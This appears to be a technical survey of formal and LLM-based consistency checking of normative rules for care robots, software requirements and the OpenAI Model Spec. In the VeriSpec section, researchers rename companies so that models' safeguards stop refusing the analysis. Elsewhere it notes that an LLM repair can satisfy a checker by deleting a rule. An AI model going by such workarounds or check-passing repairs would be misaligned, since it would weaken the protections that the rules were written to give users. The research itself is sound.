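If the exception has no response of its own, the tool leaves out the second half.

Rules with two exceptions are harder to translate. In one version of the curtain rule, the robot opens the curtains on request, unless the patient is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why, unless the patient is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) rejects an older translation of "unless" as "or" because it leads to inconsistencies in rules like this one. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) translates the rule into three cases, in which distress matters only if the patient is undressed. In LEGOS-SLEEC, the last exception that holds determines the response, even if the earlier one does not hold.

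Under both translations, the robot opens the curtains for a patient who is dressed and distressed, but the translations do not always agree. Suppose a robot reminds a patient to take a pill, unless the patient is asleep, in which case it waits, unless the pill is for the heart, in which case it sounds an alarm. If the patient is awake and the pill is for the heart, the robot gives a reminder under the three-case translation and sounds an alarm under LEGOS-SLEEC. Most readers would probably expect the reminder. A lawyer who finds the rule clear could therefore approve a different meaning from the one the tool checks.

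### Five checks

N-Check turns each kind of fault into a search for a history of events.

| Fault | What the solver looks for | There is a fault if it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant rule | A history that obeys all the other rules and breaks this one | Nothing |
| Conflict whenever a rule applies | A history that obeys every rule and triggers this one | Nothing |
| Overrestriction | A history that obeys every rule and achieves a stated purpose | Nothing |
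| Insufficiency | A history that obeys every rule and includes a stated harm | A history |
| Situational conflict | A history that has broken no rule so far, but has just triggered one that the robot can no longer obey without breaking another | A history |

The single-trigger test checks for a conflict that arises "whenever a rule applies", and the two length rules for a chatbot would pass it. Redundancy can involve several rules. Suppose one rule requires the robot to signal that it will open the curtains when asked, and another requires it to open them within 20 minutes of the signal. A third rule that it must open them within 30 minutes of the request is then redundant. If the second rule allowed 40 minutes, the third would no longer be redundant.

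To check for overrestriction and insufficiency, the team has to state the behaviour it wants and the behaviour it fears, because a solver cannot work out what a robot is for or what counts as harm. In Feng and colleagues' example of overrestriction, a robot must call for support within 10 minutes of a patient's fall and leave the patient within 15 minutes of the call. These rules are consistent. But if the team also wants the robot to stay with the patient for at least 30 minutes after a fall, no history satisfies the two rules and this purpose together, since the robot has to leave within 25 minutes of the fall.

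An example of insufficiency is the rule that the robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, unless the patient is underdressed. The team specifies exposing an underdressed patient as a harm. The solver finds a history in which the robot opens the curtains while the patient is underdressed without breaking the rule, because the exception only removes the duty to open them. To prevent the harm, the team has to add a rule that forbids opening the curtains while the patient is underdressed.

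The check covers only the harms someone has listed. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) calls it an open challenge to determine when a set of rules is sufficient.

The order of repairs also matters. If two rules conflict whenever event *A* happens, no history that obeys all the rules contains *A*, so every harm that involves *A* looks impossible and every other rule triggered by *A* looks redundant. Feng, Marsso and colleagues therefore have the team resolve conflicts first, then insufficiency and overrestriction, and redundancy last.

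### How a request traps the robot

Feng and colleagues illustrate situational conflicts with two rules about curtains:

- After a call for support, the robot opens the curtains within 40 minutes.
- After a request to open the curtains from a patient who is not underdressed, the robot does not open them for 30 minutes.

The rule about requests is the usual curtain rule with a "not" added. Nobody would want it in a real robot, but it shows clearly how timing can create a conflict.

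| Minute | Event | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Somebody calls for support | Open the curtains by minute 40 |
| 10 | The patient asks for open curtains | Keep them closed until minute 40 |
| 10 to 40 | None | Opening them breaks one rule, and leaving them closed breaks the other |

A request at minute 5 would cause no conflict, because the ban would end at minute 35 and leave the robot five minutes to open the curtains. If such a request comes between minutes 10 and 40 and the curtains are still closed, the robot cannot obey the ban and meet the deadline. This is the same kind of conflict as the real-time inconsistency between a car's warning light and its reset button.

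N-Check finds such traps with a shortcut, without testing every continuation. Time limits in SLEEC are unbroken stretches that start when a rule applies, so the tool can compare where they end. If a duty with limit *t* starts at time *i*, and a ban with limit *t*′ on the same action starts at time *i*′, the ban blocks whatever remains of the duty when

$$i + t \le i' + t'$$

For the curtains, this is 0 + 40 ≤ 10 + 30. The comparison matters only if the robot has no alternative. If the rule about support ended with "otherwise fetch a nurse within 5 minutes", the robot could let the deadline pass and fetch the nurse, so there would be no conflict.

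The shortcut misses what Feng and colleagues call transitive conflicts, which depend on something the robot will have to do later. Suppose that after a call for support, the robot must open the curtains within 40 minutes but not in the first 20, and must start dressing the patient within 20 minutes. Once dressing starts, the curtains must stay closed for 40 minutes. The call alone makes failure inevitable, no matter when the robot starts dressing the patient. The shortcut does not reveal this because the only ban on opening the curtains in force at the time of the call ends at minute 20. It should still detect a conflict when dressing starts, but the team would not learn that failure was already inevitable from the time of the call.

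### Results for nine systems

Feng and colleagues tried N-Check on nine systems, including a home-care robot, a hospital triage system, a drone that looks for tree diseases and a tool that checks data-processing agreements against European privacy law. For each system, one or two engineers and one to four experts from other fields wrote between 15 and 39 rules, 233 in total. They reviewed the rules by hand and then checked them with LEGOS-SLEEC, which took less than a minute per system. The experts, who included an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, decided whether each reported issue was relevant.

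| Fault | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict whenever a rule applies | 0 | 0 |
| Situational conflict | 20 | 0 |
| Redundant rule | 8 | 0 |
| Overrestriction | 2 | 0 |
| Insufficiency | 38 | 6 |

The paper's main figure is 62 issues, but these results add up to 68 accepted issues, and the list of repairs covers 63. Feng and colleagues do not explain the differences.

The 20 situational conflicts are the best evidence for the method, because they remained after a review by the people who wrote the rules. Each involved two or three rules and arose only for particular values of two or three of the 20 to 33 measures, so a reviewer would have had to imagine a fairly specific situation to notice one.

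The 38 cases of insufficiency are weaker evidence for the solver, because somebody first had to think of each harm, and a person who reread 30 rules with that harm in mind might also have noticed that none prevented it. Some cases led to long discussions, for example about whether it is bad if patients can disconnect the sensors that monitor their health. All six rejected reports came from descriptions of harm that were too general.

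The people who wrote the rules and judged the reports also co-authored the paper. Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the tool's developers, which helps, but independent judges might have rejected more of the reports. The study also didn't compare the tool with a second manual review of the same length. The participants said they would rather have skipped their manual review and gone straight to the tool, which would have saved them at least ten hours.

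To fix the issues, the teams added 52 rules, refined 20, deleted nine and made six merges, for a total of 87 changes. They left one issue unresolved because it was too complex. The repaired specifications are therefore longer than the originals. The team for a system that makes cars give way to emergency vehicles started with 19 rules and added 20, which roughly quadruples the number of pairs of rules a later reviewer would have to compare.

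### Two repairs for a care robot

Calinescu and colleagues show what such repairs look like for the home-care robot. Two of its rules concern emergency calls:

- After a smoke alarm, the robot calls emergency support within 2 minutes.
- After a fall, it calls emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not agree, in which case it must not call for 4 minutes.

Suppose someone falls and does not agree to a call, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The robot must call by minute 3 but must not call before minute 4. The proposed repair shortens the ban on calling to one minute, so it ends before the deadline for the alarm call.

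This resolves the example but not every conflict between the rules. If the smoke alarm sounds first and the fall happens 90 seconds later, the one-minute ban runs past the 2-minute deadline, and a robot that has not yet called cannot obey both rules. It can avoid this conflict by calling as soon as the alarm sounds, but the rules do not require that.

The shorter ban also gives the person's refusal less weight when there is no fire, because the robot may now call for help one minute after the refusal. A more precise repair would keep the 4-minute ban and add an exception for smoke. SLEEC exceptions can test only measures, and the smoke alarm is an event, so the team would first have to add a measure for smoke. Calinescu and colleagues give the alarm priority over the refusal when they describe how the robot's software should work. Most people would probably want this, but the revised rules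 do not include it, so a reviewer who reads only the rules would not know about it.

The rule about falls is also overrestrictive. An unconscious person cannot agree to anything, so the rule forbids the robot from calling for help when help matters most. Calinescu and colleagues repair the rule by applying the ban only if the person is responsive. The robot then needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognizing whether the person answers.

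A method that only compares pairs of rules, as an older approach to SLEEC does with a model checker, would miss this fault, because the rule about falls conflicts with the robot's purpose and not with another rule. But finding the fault depends in large part on whoever states the purpose, since anyone who writes down that the robot must help an unconscious person is already close to seeing the problem. The solver then determines whether any combination of rules prevents the robot from helping.

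### Background assumptions from a language model

The solver also needs the background assumption that an unconscious person does not agree to the call, or it may find a history in which an unconscious person agrees. It needs similar assumptions about how events relate. Feng, Marsso and colleagues give the example of a device that must both mute notifications and send the user a warning when its battery is low. A person sees the conflict immediately, but the solver treats the two actions as unrelated.

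They asked a language model to propose such relations for the nine systems, giving a reason before each answer. A filter removed proposals that contradicted one another, and people from law, ethics, philosophy and psychology reviewed the rest. The review took between 4 and 30 minutes per system. The reviewers accepted 53 of 103 proposals overall, including 15 of 20 for the hospital triage system but only 6 of 25 for the emergency-vehicle system.

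With the accepted assumptions, the solver found 13 new issues in the same rules: seven redundancies and six conflicts that occur whenever a rule applies. The earlier evaluation had found no conflicts of this kind. Its result was correct for the rules as given to the solver, but it missed these six because nobody had written down facts that seemed too obvious to mention.

Feng, Marsso and colleagues also tested how people write rules with and without automated checking. A philosopher and a psychologist, working without guidance, wrote 19 rules for an app that monitors lung patients, and these had no conflicts. A lawyer and a doctor wrote 57 rules for a robot that supports people with dementia, using a method that takes them through all the robot's abilities. These rules contained 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies. The researchers judged that checking so many rules by hand was not feasible,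 as 57 rules form 1,596 pairs, compared with 171 for 19 rules.

The groups then swapped systems and used automated checks as well. They wrote 28 and 26 rules and resolved every reported issue, but this took at least twice as long as using the structured method alone. Because they also wrote far fewer rules than the 57, the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the checking. The participants were again co-authors.

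### Explaining the faults to people without training in logic

An ethicist cannot do much with a proof of unsatisfiability, so when the solver proves that no suitable history exists, LEGOS-SLEEC traces the proof back to the rules and highlights the parts that the proof used. When the solver finds a history, the tool lists its events and measures. For a situational conflict, it does both. In one example, a patient falls at the moment the robot calls for support. One rule requires the robot to keep a fallen patient company, and another forbids the robot from doing so after a call for support. The tool shows the two events and highlights the conflicting parts of both rules.

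Participants still found the tool hard to use, according to complaints reported in *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025). The eight participants included an ethicist, a lawyer, a doctor and two engineers. The tool did not point out typing errors or undefined terms, so participants had to guess what was wrong. Its reports also listed the value of every measure at every moment, although only a few mattered. When the tool found the rules insufficient, its reports did not indicate which ones might need changing.

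A new version has an editor that catches such errors, shows only the relevant measures and lists the rules that mention the same events as a given harm. Kolyakov and colleagues tested it with a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer. Each used the old version on two systems and the new version on two others. On average, they resolved situational conflicts about 40% faster with the new version and cases of insufficiency about twice as fast. With only four people, individual differences matter a great deal. On the home-care robot, for example, the doctor resolved a conflict faster with the old version than either of the two people who used the new one. The list of related rules helped when it was short, but a list of nine was little better than rereading the whole set.

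Language models can also explain the output of the older pairwise checker, which describes a conflict as a sequence of event names and clock ticks. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* gives early results for its repair assistant, SLEEC-LLM, which also turns these sequences into plain English. Two groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology had 25 minutes to resolve four faults that the researchers had planted. With the language model, both groups resolved all four, and one group did so in half the time. Without it, on a different system, each group resolved two before time ran out.

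The participants found the explanations helpful, although some of the suggested rules contained syntax errors. The researchers counted a repair as successful if the checker no longer reported a conflict. Deleting one of two conflicting rules passes that test, and the model's suggestions can include such deletions. The researchers do not report whether the repaired rules still protected patients as the people who wrote the original rules intended.

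## Written requirements translated into logic by a language model

The people who wrote rules for care robots had to learn a restricted language, and Bosch's engineers had to declare thousands of variables before their tool could check anything. A language model can now do much of this work from ordinary prose. Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, uses one to check software requirements. A developer describes a feature in a chat, and the model writes a list of requirements for it. Before Kiro designs or writes any code, the developer can run an optional check with three stages, which Kiro's *Requirements analysis* describes:

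1. The language model rewrites vague requirements as statements about observable behaviour.
2. It translates each one into a formula for an SMT solver.
3. The solver searches the formulas for conflicts and gaps.

Developers never have to look at a formula, because the tool presents each finding as a question with two answers. One keeps the requirement as it is, and the other makes a specific change. According to Kiro's *Analyze requirements*, the check takes minutes, and developers can also type their own answer or dismiss the question.

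Earlier tools involved people more closely in the translation. Bertram, Kausch and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Natural Language Processing for a Consistency Checking Toolchain of Automotive Requirements*, had the language model GPT-J turn Daimler's requirements into restricted English. They corrected its mistakes by hand, and an ordinary program then produced the formulas for the solver Z3. An engineer could read the restricted English and see what the solver would check. Fazelnia, Mirakhorli and Bagheri (2024), in *Translation Titans, Reasoning Challenges*, also paired a language model with an SMT solver to find conflicting requirements. Kiro hides the formulas, which makes the check much easier to use, but developers can no longer see whether a formula matches what they meant.

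### Decisions made during rewriting

In one of Kiro's examples, a platform for managing rental properties has two contradictory requirements for when an owner deletes a property. One requires the platform to remove the record, and the other requires it to "implement soft deletion", which means hiding the record but keeping it for audits. A solver could also do little with the phrase "implement soft deletion", because it would become a single true-or-false variable with no connection to anything else.

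Under the rewritten requirements, the system hides the deleted record from users and keeps it for auditors. The model also adds three requirements for situations the original list left out. Under one of them, the system rejects the deletion if the property has active leases.

These changes make the text easier to check, but they also settle questions the developer should decide. The developer may have wanted the record permanently deleted, or wanted owners to be able to delete a property they had sold with its tenants. The solver can't report the original contradiction because the rewriting has already removed it. Kiro does this rewriting automatically in the background, so a developer who doesn't compare the old and new text may never notice that a choice was made.

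### Five rules for an order system

Kiro's developers use five rules for a shop to illustrate the solver's role. In the formulas, *s* means that a customer submits an order, *i* that the item is in stock, *c* that the customer cancels, and *k* that the order is already cancelled and refunded. The shop can respond by fulfilling the order (*f*), putting it on backorder (*b*) or refunding the payments (*r*).

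| Rule | In English | In logic |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Fulfil a submitted order if the item is in stock | $s \land i \Rightarrow f$ |
| R2 | Put a submitted order on backorder if the item is out of stock | $s \land \neg i \Rightarrow b$ |
| R3 | Never put any order on backorder | $\neg b$ |
| R4 | Refund all payments when the customer cancels | $c \Rightarrow r$ |
| R5 | Do not fulfil an order that is cancelled and refunded | $k \Rightarrow \neg f$ |

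All five rules can hold together if nobody submits an order, so a plain satisfiability check passes. Kiro therefore asserts the trigger of R2, that a customer submits an order for an out-of-stock item. R2 then requires a backorder, which R3 forbids, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" with the minimal core R2 and R3. A careful reader would probably have found this conflict too.

The other conflict is easier to miss. Suppose a customer submits an order again after cancelling it and getting a refund, so that *s* and *k* are both true. The rules don't determine whether the item is in stock, so the solver has to consider both cases.

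| Stock | What the rules require | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Available | R1 requires the shop to fulfil the order, and R5 forbids it | R1 and R5 |
| Not available | R2 requires a backorder, and R3 forbids it | R2 and R3 |

No response satisfies the rules in either case. If the developer fixes the backorder problem by deleting R3 and repeats the query, the solver finds a solution in which the item is out of stock and the order goes on backorder. R1 and R5 still conflict whenever the item is in stock. The solver avoids this conflict by setting the item to out of stock, but the shop's software can't choose whether an item is in stock. To find the conflict, the query must also assert that the item is in stock. Kiro's other search does this when it looks for pairs of rules whose triggers can hold together while their requirements conflict.

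To find a gap, the solver looks for a situation in which none of R1, R2, R4 and R5 applies. It leaves out R3, which always applies and would hide every gap. R1 and R2 together cover every submitted order, so the query reduces to

$$\neg s \land \neg c \land \neg k$$

This is satisfiable and describes an order already in the system while the customer does nothing. Kiro's developers say the specification needs another rule here, but the shop may have nothing to do until the next event.

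The same test misses a more serious gap. After a customer cancels, R4 requires a refund, but R5 forbids fulfilling the order only after the refund has gone through, so the rules let the shop send the goods between the cancellation and the refund. The test counts this period as covered because R4 applies, although no rule says whether the order may be fulfilled. Under Menghi and colleagues' definition for requirements tables, this would count as a gap because each output is checked separately. Kiro might still find it, because the solver also generates examples of permitted and forbidden behaviour, and a language model picks out the surprising ones for the developer to confirm.

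### Facts that the rules leave out

Whether these findings matter depends on facts about the shop that the five rules do not contain.

| Finding | Background assumption that would remove it |
|---|---|
| R2 and R3 conflict | Items never run out, for example because the shop sells only downloads |
| R1 and R5 conflict | Submitting a cancelled order again always creates a new order |
| No rule applies between events | None that is realistic, since orders often have to wait |

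An assumption can also reveal a conflict, as it did in the rules for robots and care systems. If R3 said "never delay an order", the solver would need the assumption that a backorder is a delay to detect the conflict.

Kiro asks the language model several times for such facts and keeps those that come up often enough. This should work for facts that hold everywhere, such as that a duration is never negative, but it works less well for facts that differ between businesses. For example, most online shops may create a new order when a customer orders again, so the model could propose this assumption nearly every time. In a shop that reopens the old order, the assumption would be false and would hide a real conflict. Experts rejected almost half of the assumptions that a language model proposed for the robots and care systems. Kiro's developers say that better models of what is possible in a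 domain offer the most room for improvement.

A solver can also report a necessary requirement as redundant, because it treats the other requirements as facts. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine, and Z3 reported that two were redundant. One of these requires the machine to stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the pressure in the patient's venous line falls below a limit. Another requirement is that the pressure always stays at least 22.5 mmHg from that limit. If all the requirements hold, the pressure never gets low enough to trigger the alarm, so the alarm rule has no effect. But the alarm is there in case something goes wrong and the pressure does fall, and deleting the rule could be fatal. Hall and Eiers recommend that an engineer review such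 reports.

### Ten translations of one sentence

A language model may translate the same sentence differently each time. Kiro uses this variation to look for ambiguity. It has the model translate each requirement several times, then groups the translations by meaning. Two translations go in the same group if a solver finds them equivalent, so translations that differ only in the order of their conditions are grouped together. The solver checks equivalence with the same pair of queries that AWS uses to compare an old access policy with a new one.

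Entropy then measures how evenly the translations are spread over the groups. If *p*ᵢ is the share of translations in group *i*, the usual formula is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Suppose "remove the record" means permanent deletion in seven out of ten translations and hiding the record in the other three. The entropy is −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88 bits.

| How ten translations divide | Entropy |
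|---|---|
| All ten agree | 0 bits |
| Nine and one | 0.47 bits |
| Seven and three | 0.88 bits |
| Five and five | 1 bit |
| All ten differ | 3.32 bits |

Kiro compares the result with two adjustable thresholds. If the result is below the lower one, Kiro uses the most common translation without asking the developer. If it is above the upper one, Kiro rejects the sentence as one the model cannot translate reliably, and the developer has to reword it. For results in between, the solver finds a situation in which the two most common translations differ, and the developer chooses the intended one.

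Entropy does not measure how much a difference matters. Translations that disagree about whether a customer's data still exists can have the same entropy as translations that disagree about whether "up to 200" includes 200. The lower threshold can also hide a correct reading. If it were 0.5 bits, a nine-to-one split would pass without a question, even if the developer meant the minority translation.

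### When translations disagree

Hall and Eiers had their model translate each of the 64 dialysis requirements five times, and the translations of 12 requirements differed in meaning. Some of the disagreements exposed a real ambiguity. The document sets one threshold for detecting air in the blood at flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and another at "200 to 400 mL/min". The translations differed at exactly 200, which falls in both ranges, and two programmers could easily implement it differently too.

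It is less clear how many of the 12 requirements were ambiguous to people. The reported figures imply that they averaged about four different meanings across five translations, which looks more like model error than a sentence with two readings. Hall and Eiers also report that only 44% of all pairs of translations agreed. This doesn't fit their other results, because agreeing pairs from the 52 requirements without any disagreement would alone make up 81% of the total.

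The model then rewrote the 12 requirements using the situations on which its translations had disagreed, and afterwards all the translations agreed. The new text is therefore less ambiguous for the model, but someone who knows the machine would need to check whether it gives the right threshold at 200 mL/min.

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, test a model's translation by having the model turn a rule into a formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a second formula. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. On 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 produced equivalent formulas for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. Rules with exceptions were among the hardest, because the model sometimes restated an exception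 as a positive rule when translating back into English, which gave the second formula the opposite meaning.

One of the researchers also compared 25 formulas with the original rules, without knowing the solver's verdict.

| Solver's verdict | Rules | Formula captures the rule | One detail is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two formulas agree | 14 | 13 | 1 |
| The two formulas disagree | 11 | 8 | 3 |

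Disagreement flagged three of the four faulty formulas, but eight of the 11 warnings were for correct formulas. A correct formula can trigger a warning if the model makes a mistake later, when it writes the English version or the second formula. With only 25 rules, the difference in warning rates between faulty and correct formulas could easily be due to chance.

### When translations agree

Ten translations by one model are not independent, so they can all contain the same error. Hall and Eiers point out that a model tends to choose the reading that was most common in its training data, or to leave out conditions that the text only implies. If it does this every time, the entropy is zero even though the formula is wrong. For example, all ten translations might interpret "remove the record" as permanent deletion, although everyone at the company uses "remove" to mean moving a record to the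 archive.

The round trip has the same weakness. If the first formula leaves out a condition, the English version will probably leave it out too, and so will the second formula. The round trip also detects ambiguity poorly. Once the first formula has put 200 mL/min in the lower range, the English version can state that explicitly, and the second formula will match the first.

*FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a more independent check. A program derives possible readings of the sentence from a hand-built grammar of English, and a solver compares the language model's formula with them. Because the readings come from the grammar rather than from more samples of the model, the check can catch a condition that the model leaves out every time. However, it certifies any formula that matches at least one reading, so it could certify either reading of an ambiguous sentence. It also abstains when the analysis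 is inconclusive.

### How accurate are the translations?

Kiro's developers say language models seem quite good at formalizing individual requirements, but they give no accuracy figures. They also cite work at MIT and Airbus by Norheim and colleagues (2024), who found only weak evidence that language models can formalize requirements. Other studies have measured accuracy, though on different tasks.

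Req2Spec, a tool that predates the use of large language models for this task, correctly formalized 71% of a set of requirements at Bosch, according to *Working Document -- Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models* (2025). Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, trained a system on feedback from a solver and tested it on more than 200,000 requirements from aerospace, robotics and other fields. Solvers confirmed that 86% of its temporal-logic formulas were satisfiable, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference formula. Equivalence is a strict test, because a formula can fail over a single boundary value and the reference may be only one of several reasonable readings. Still, the gap between the two figures shows that a satisfiable formula can easily have the wrong meaning.

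A survey of 38 studies, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), reports the same pattern. In a test of translating descriptions of planning problems into a formal language, 96% of the results were well formed. But GPT-4o, now an old model, captured the intended problem in only 25% of cases, and the best specially trained model did so in 34%. None of the surveyed studies reports an error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks.

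If the errors were independent, a 10% error rate would give a 400-rule specification about 40 wrong formulas. Each could produce a false conflict or hide a real one. The error rate was probably lower for Hall and Eiers's requirements, since the round trip reproduced all 64 formulas. But those requirements are short, the researchers supplied a fixed list of 85 variables, and reproducing a formula doesn't prove it was right. Requirements about the order of events were harder to represent because the formulas describe only the machine's current state.

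*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) reports that models make errors when they omit part of a sentence, add meaning that isn't there, or cover only the common cases. These errors are hard to notice because the resulting formula is syntactically valid and usually looks reasonable, and nothing in it would cause a solver to reject it.

Hall and Eiers tested how well solvers catch faulty requirements by altering each of the 64 requirements in turn. For example, one requirement has the machine disconnect the patient and sound an alarm if the dialysis fluid is colder than 33°C, and the altered version requires the opposite. Every altered set was still satisfiable, so the consistency check found none of the faults. Comparing the new formulas with the originals exposed 63 of them. This comparison is useful when someone edits an approved specification, but a developer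 with a first draft has no correct version to compare it with.

A wrong formula can also lead the model to wrong answers. In another experiment, Hall and Eiers's model answered 65 questions about what the dialysis machine must do in a given situation. Without feedback from the solver, 55% of its answers followed from the formulas. This rose to 80% when the solver reported which requirements an answer violated, and to 98.5% when it also gave a counterexample. But the solver checked answers against the translated requirements, so if a translation was wrong, the feedback would push the model towards a wrong answer.

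### Two formalizations of the same manual

A translation into logic is easier to trust if a second formalization, written for a different purpose, agrees with it. Companies are starting to need such translations for AI agents, which have to follow manuals written for human staff. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) translate company policies into logic to check a model's written answers. In *MANTRA*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) do the same to check sequences of actions, and use a solver to compare two formalizations of each passage.

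One of their manuals covers buying office equipment. If a monitor is in stock, the agent must have a warehouse worker fetch it and must not order a new one. From this passage, GPT-5.4 separately writes two things:

- a list of checks for one particular request, such as that the agent looks up the stock before it assigns a worker
- a general model of the procedure, which defines when the agent may use each tool and what changes when it does

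Z3 then searches all sequences of up to 16 tool calls for two kinds of disagreement.

| Sequence the solver looks for | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| It passes all the checks, but uses a tool when the model forbids it | A check is missing, or the model is too strict |
| The model allows it, but it fails exactly one check | The check is too strict, or the model is too loose |

Suppose the checks require the agent to look up the stock and assign a worker, but do not forbid a new order. The solver can return a sequence in which the agent looks up the monitor, assigns a worker to fetch it and then orders another. This sequence passes the checks but violates the model, which allows an order only if the monitor is out of stock. A language model examines the sequence and selects which formalization to correct, and the solver searches again. This repeats for up to five rounds.

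Anand and colleagues generated 703 test cases and kept 285, or 41%. The share varied widely between manuals. They kept 57 of the 80 cases based on an airline's customer-service rules, but only 43 of the 164 based on a much longer cabin-safety manual. These figures don't give an error rate, because the researchers did not review the unresolved disagreements, and some of the discarded cases may have been correct.

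They inspected every case that passed automatically, removed a few for technical reasons, and found none in which both formalizations contained the same invented rule. Agreement between the checks and the model is better evidence than agreement among repeated translations, because the two have different forms and a mistake is less likely to look the same in both. But GPT-5.4 wrote both from the same passage, and each round of corrections makes them more alike. A condition missing from both would also be harder to notice during an inspection than an invented one.

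MANTRA also tests only whether the translations agree with each other, and it takes the manual as given. It formalizes only selected passages, so the solver can find a contradiction between rules in different chapters only when both chapters are in the same selection.

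## The OpenAI Model Spec audited by a language model

VeriSpec, a tool by Xie and colleagues, uses a language model to look for conflicts between the rules of a model spec without translating them from English into logic. They argue that translation loses much of a spec's meaning, because formal languages blur the differences between *may*, *should* and *must* and have trouble with defaults and exceptions. A language model can take those differences into account, but it cannot prove anything and tends to report conflicts that aren't real, so much of VeriSpec's design aims to reduce false reports. In the OpenAI Model Spec of August 18, 2026, it reported 13 conflicts, of which reviewers accepted five.

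### Five levels of authority

Each section of the Model Spec has one of five levels of authority, which applies to the rules in it. If rules from different levels conflict, the model should follow the higher-level rule. OpenAI calls this ranking the chain of command.

| Level | What can override a rule at this level | Rules in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nothing | 190 |
| System | A message from OpenAI | 15 |
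| Developer | An explicit instruction from the developer | 5 |
| User | An explicit instruction from the user or developer | 87 |
| Guideline | An instruction, or just a hint from the context | 108 |

The same ranking covers messages. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a developer's message outranks a user's, and text that the model finds on a website has no authority unless a higher instruction grants it some. Rules at the two lowest levels, user and guideline, differ in how easily they can be overridden. A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing, but overriding the user-level rules on truthfulness and objectivity requires an explicit instruction.

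The ranking cannot settle a conflict between two rules at the same level. When a user's messages conflict, the later one overrides the earlier one, but the sections of a document have no such order. Under the 2025 edition, the model should default to inaction when root-level principles conflict.

VeriSpec therefore compares only rules at the same level, which cuts the number of pairs to check by about two-thirds, from 81,810 to 27,589.

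### From 405 rules to 32 groups

Language models often refuse to analyse a model spec in depth because the names of real companies and models in it trigger their safeguards. Xie and colleagues avoided this by replacing names such as OpenAI and GPT-4.1 with invented ones, then used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to find the spec's rules.

OpenAI had already marked 279 passages of the Model Spec with short codes. It does not document what the codes mean, but its test prompts for the Model Spec use the same ones, which suggests that each code marks a principle. Claude Code marked another 126 passages, for a total of 405. A passage counts as a principle if it tells the model how to behave in a situation and is specific enough about both to judge whether the model complied. Permissions such as "The assistant may refuse" count, but descriptions of what can happen, such as "the assistant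 may encounter errors", do not.

Each principle then becomes a rule with a level, a trigger and a required behaviour. Here are two of the rules in simplified form.

| Part of the rule | Preserving text | Working code |
|---|---|---|
| Level | User | User |
| Trigger | The user asks the model to transform a text | The model writes code that somebody will run |
| Required behaviour | Change nothing that the user did not ask to change | The code should typically have no syntax errors |
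| Topic | Fidelity in transforming text | Keeping to a format |

VeriSpec also attaches context to each rule, including the original sentence and any definitions, worked examples, exceptions and advice on trade-offs that help interpret it. This context matters because text a few paragraphs away resolves many apparent conflicts.

A program checked that every marked passage had produced exactly one rule and that each rule was still linked to its source. It could not check whether Claude Code had described each rule's trigger correctly. A model can make the same kind of error when translating requirements into formulas, but the error does less damage here because the checker also gets the original wording.

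To decide which rules to compare, Xie and colleagues grouped them by topic. Three instances of the language model separately proposed topics, each with a yes-or-no test for whether a rule belongs to it. Two more instances applied the tests to a sample of 40 rules, and the researchers revised the one test on which the two disagreed too often. They then merged similar topics and split the largest, which left 45 topics, with 162 rules belonging to more than one. They had hidden the document's cross-references from the model so that they could check the topics against them. Rules that OpenAI had cross-referenced shared a topic about seven times as often as random pairs, so the topics capture some of the relationships that OpenAI had in mind.

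Dividing the topics by level produced 113 groups, many with only one or two rules. VeriSpec merged the small groups with related ones at the same level, based on shared rules, shared examples and closeness in the text. This left 32 units of 5 to 26 rules each. One of the five conflicts is between the rules on preserving text and on working code. These rules belong to different topics, so the checker would probably never have compared them without the merging.

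### What a report has to contain

The checker, Claude Opus 5, reads one unit at a time, together with the context of its rules. It may report a pair of rules only if it can supply:

- a witness in which both rules apply
- an argument that no response satisfies both rules in that situation
- an argument that the context does not resolve the conflict

For the two rules in the table, the witness is a case in which a user supplies code with a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments and wants only the code back. The code won't run if the model leaves the error in, but correcting it means making a change the user did not ask for. The checker's argument on context was that the document does not rank the two rules, and that the model can't explain the problem outside the code because the user wants nothing else in the response.

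The arguments can be wrong, but they are specific enough to challenge. A reviewer can try to come up with a response that satisfies both rules, which is much easier than assessing a general claim that two passages are in tension.

Xie and colleagues ran the checker five times on each unit, which took 160 requests. GPT-6 Astra produced similar findings at a higher cost. Anthropic's restrictions on cyber content blocked most of the requests to Claude Fable 5.1, even though the company names had been removed. A commercial model's safeguards can therefore limit an auditor's ability to use it as the checker.

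### Results against simpler methods

Xie and colleagues compared VeriSpec with five simpler methods. All used Claude Opus 5 and had five attempts. Two reviewers separately examined each report, then discussed those they disagreed on.

| What the model reads | Must it supply the three items? | Reported | Validated | Precision | Total cost | Cost per validated conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
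| Whole document, as an agent | No | 9 | 0 | 0% | $27.66 | None validated |
| Whole document, in one prompt | No | 16 | 0 | 0% | $4.92 | None validated |
| One section at a time, original text | Yes | 10 | 1 | 10% | $58.64 | $58.64 |
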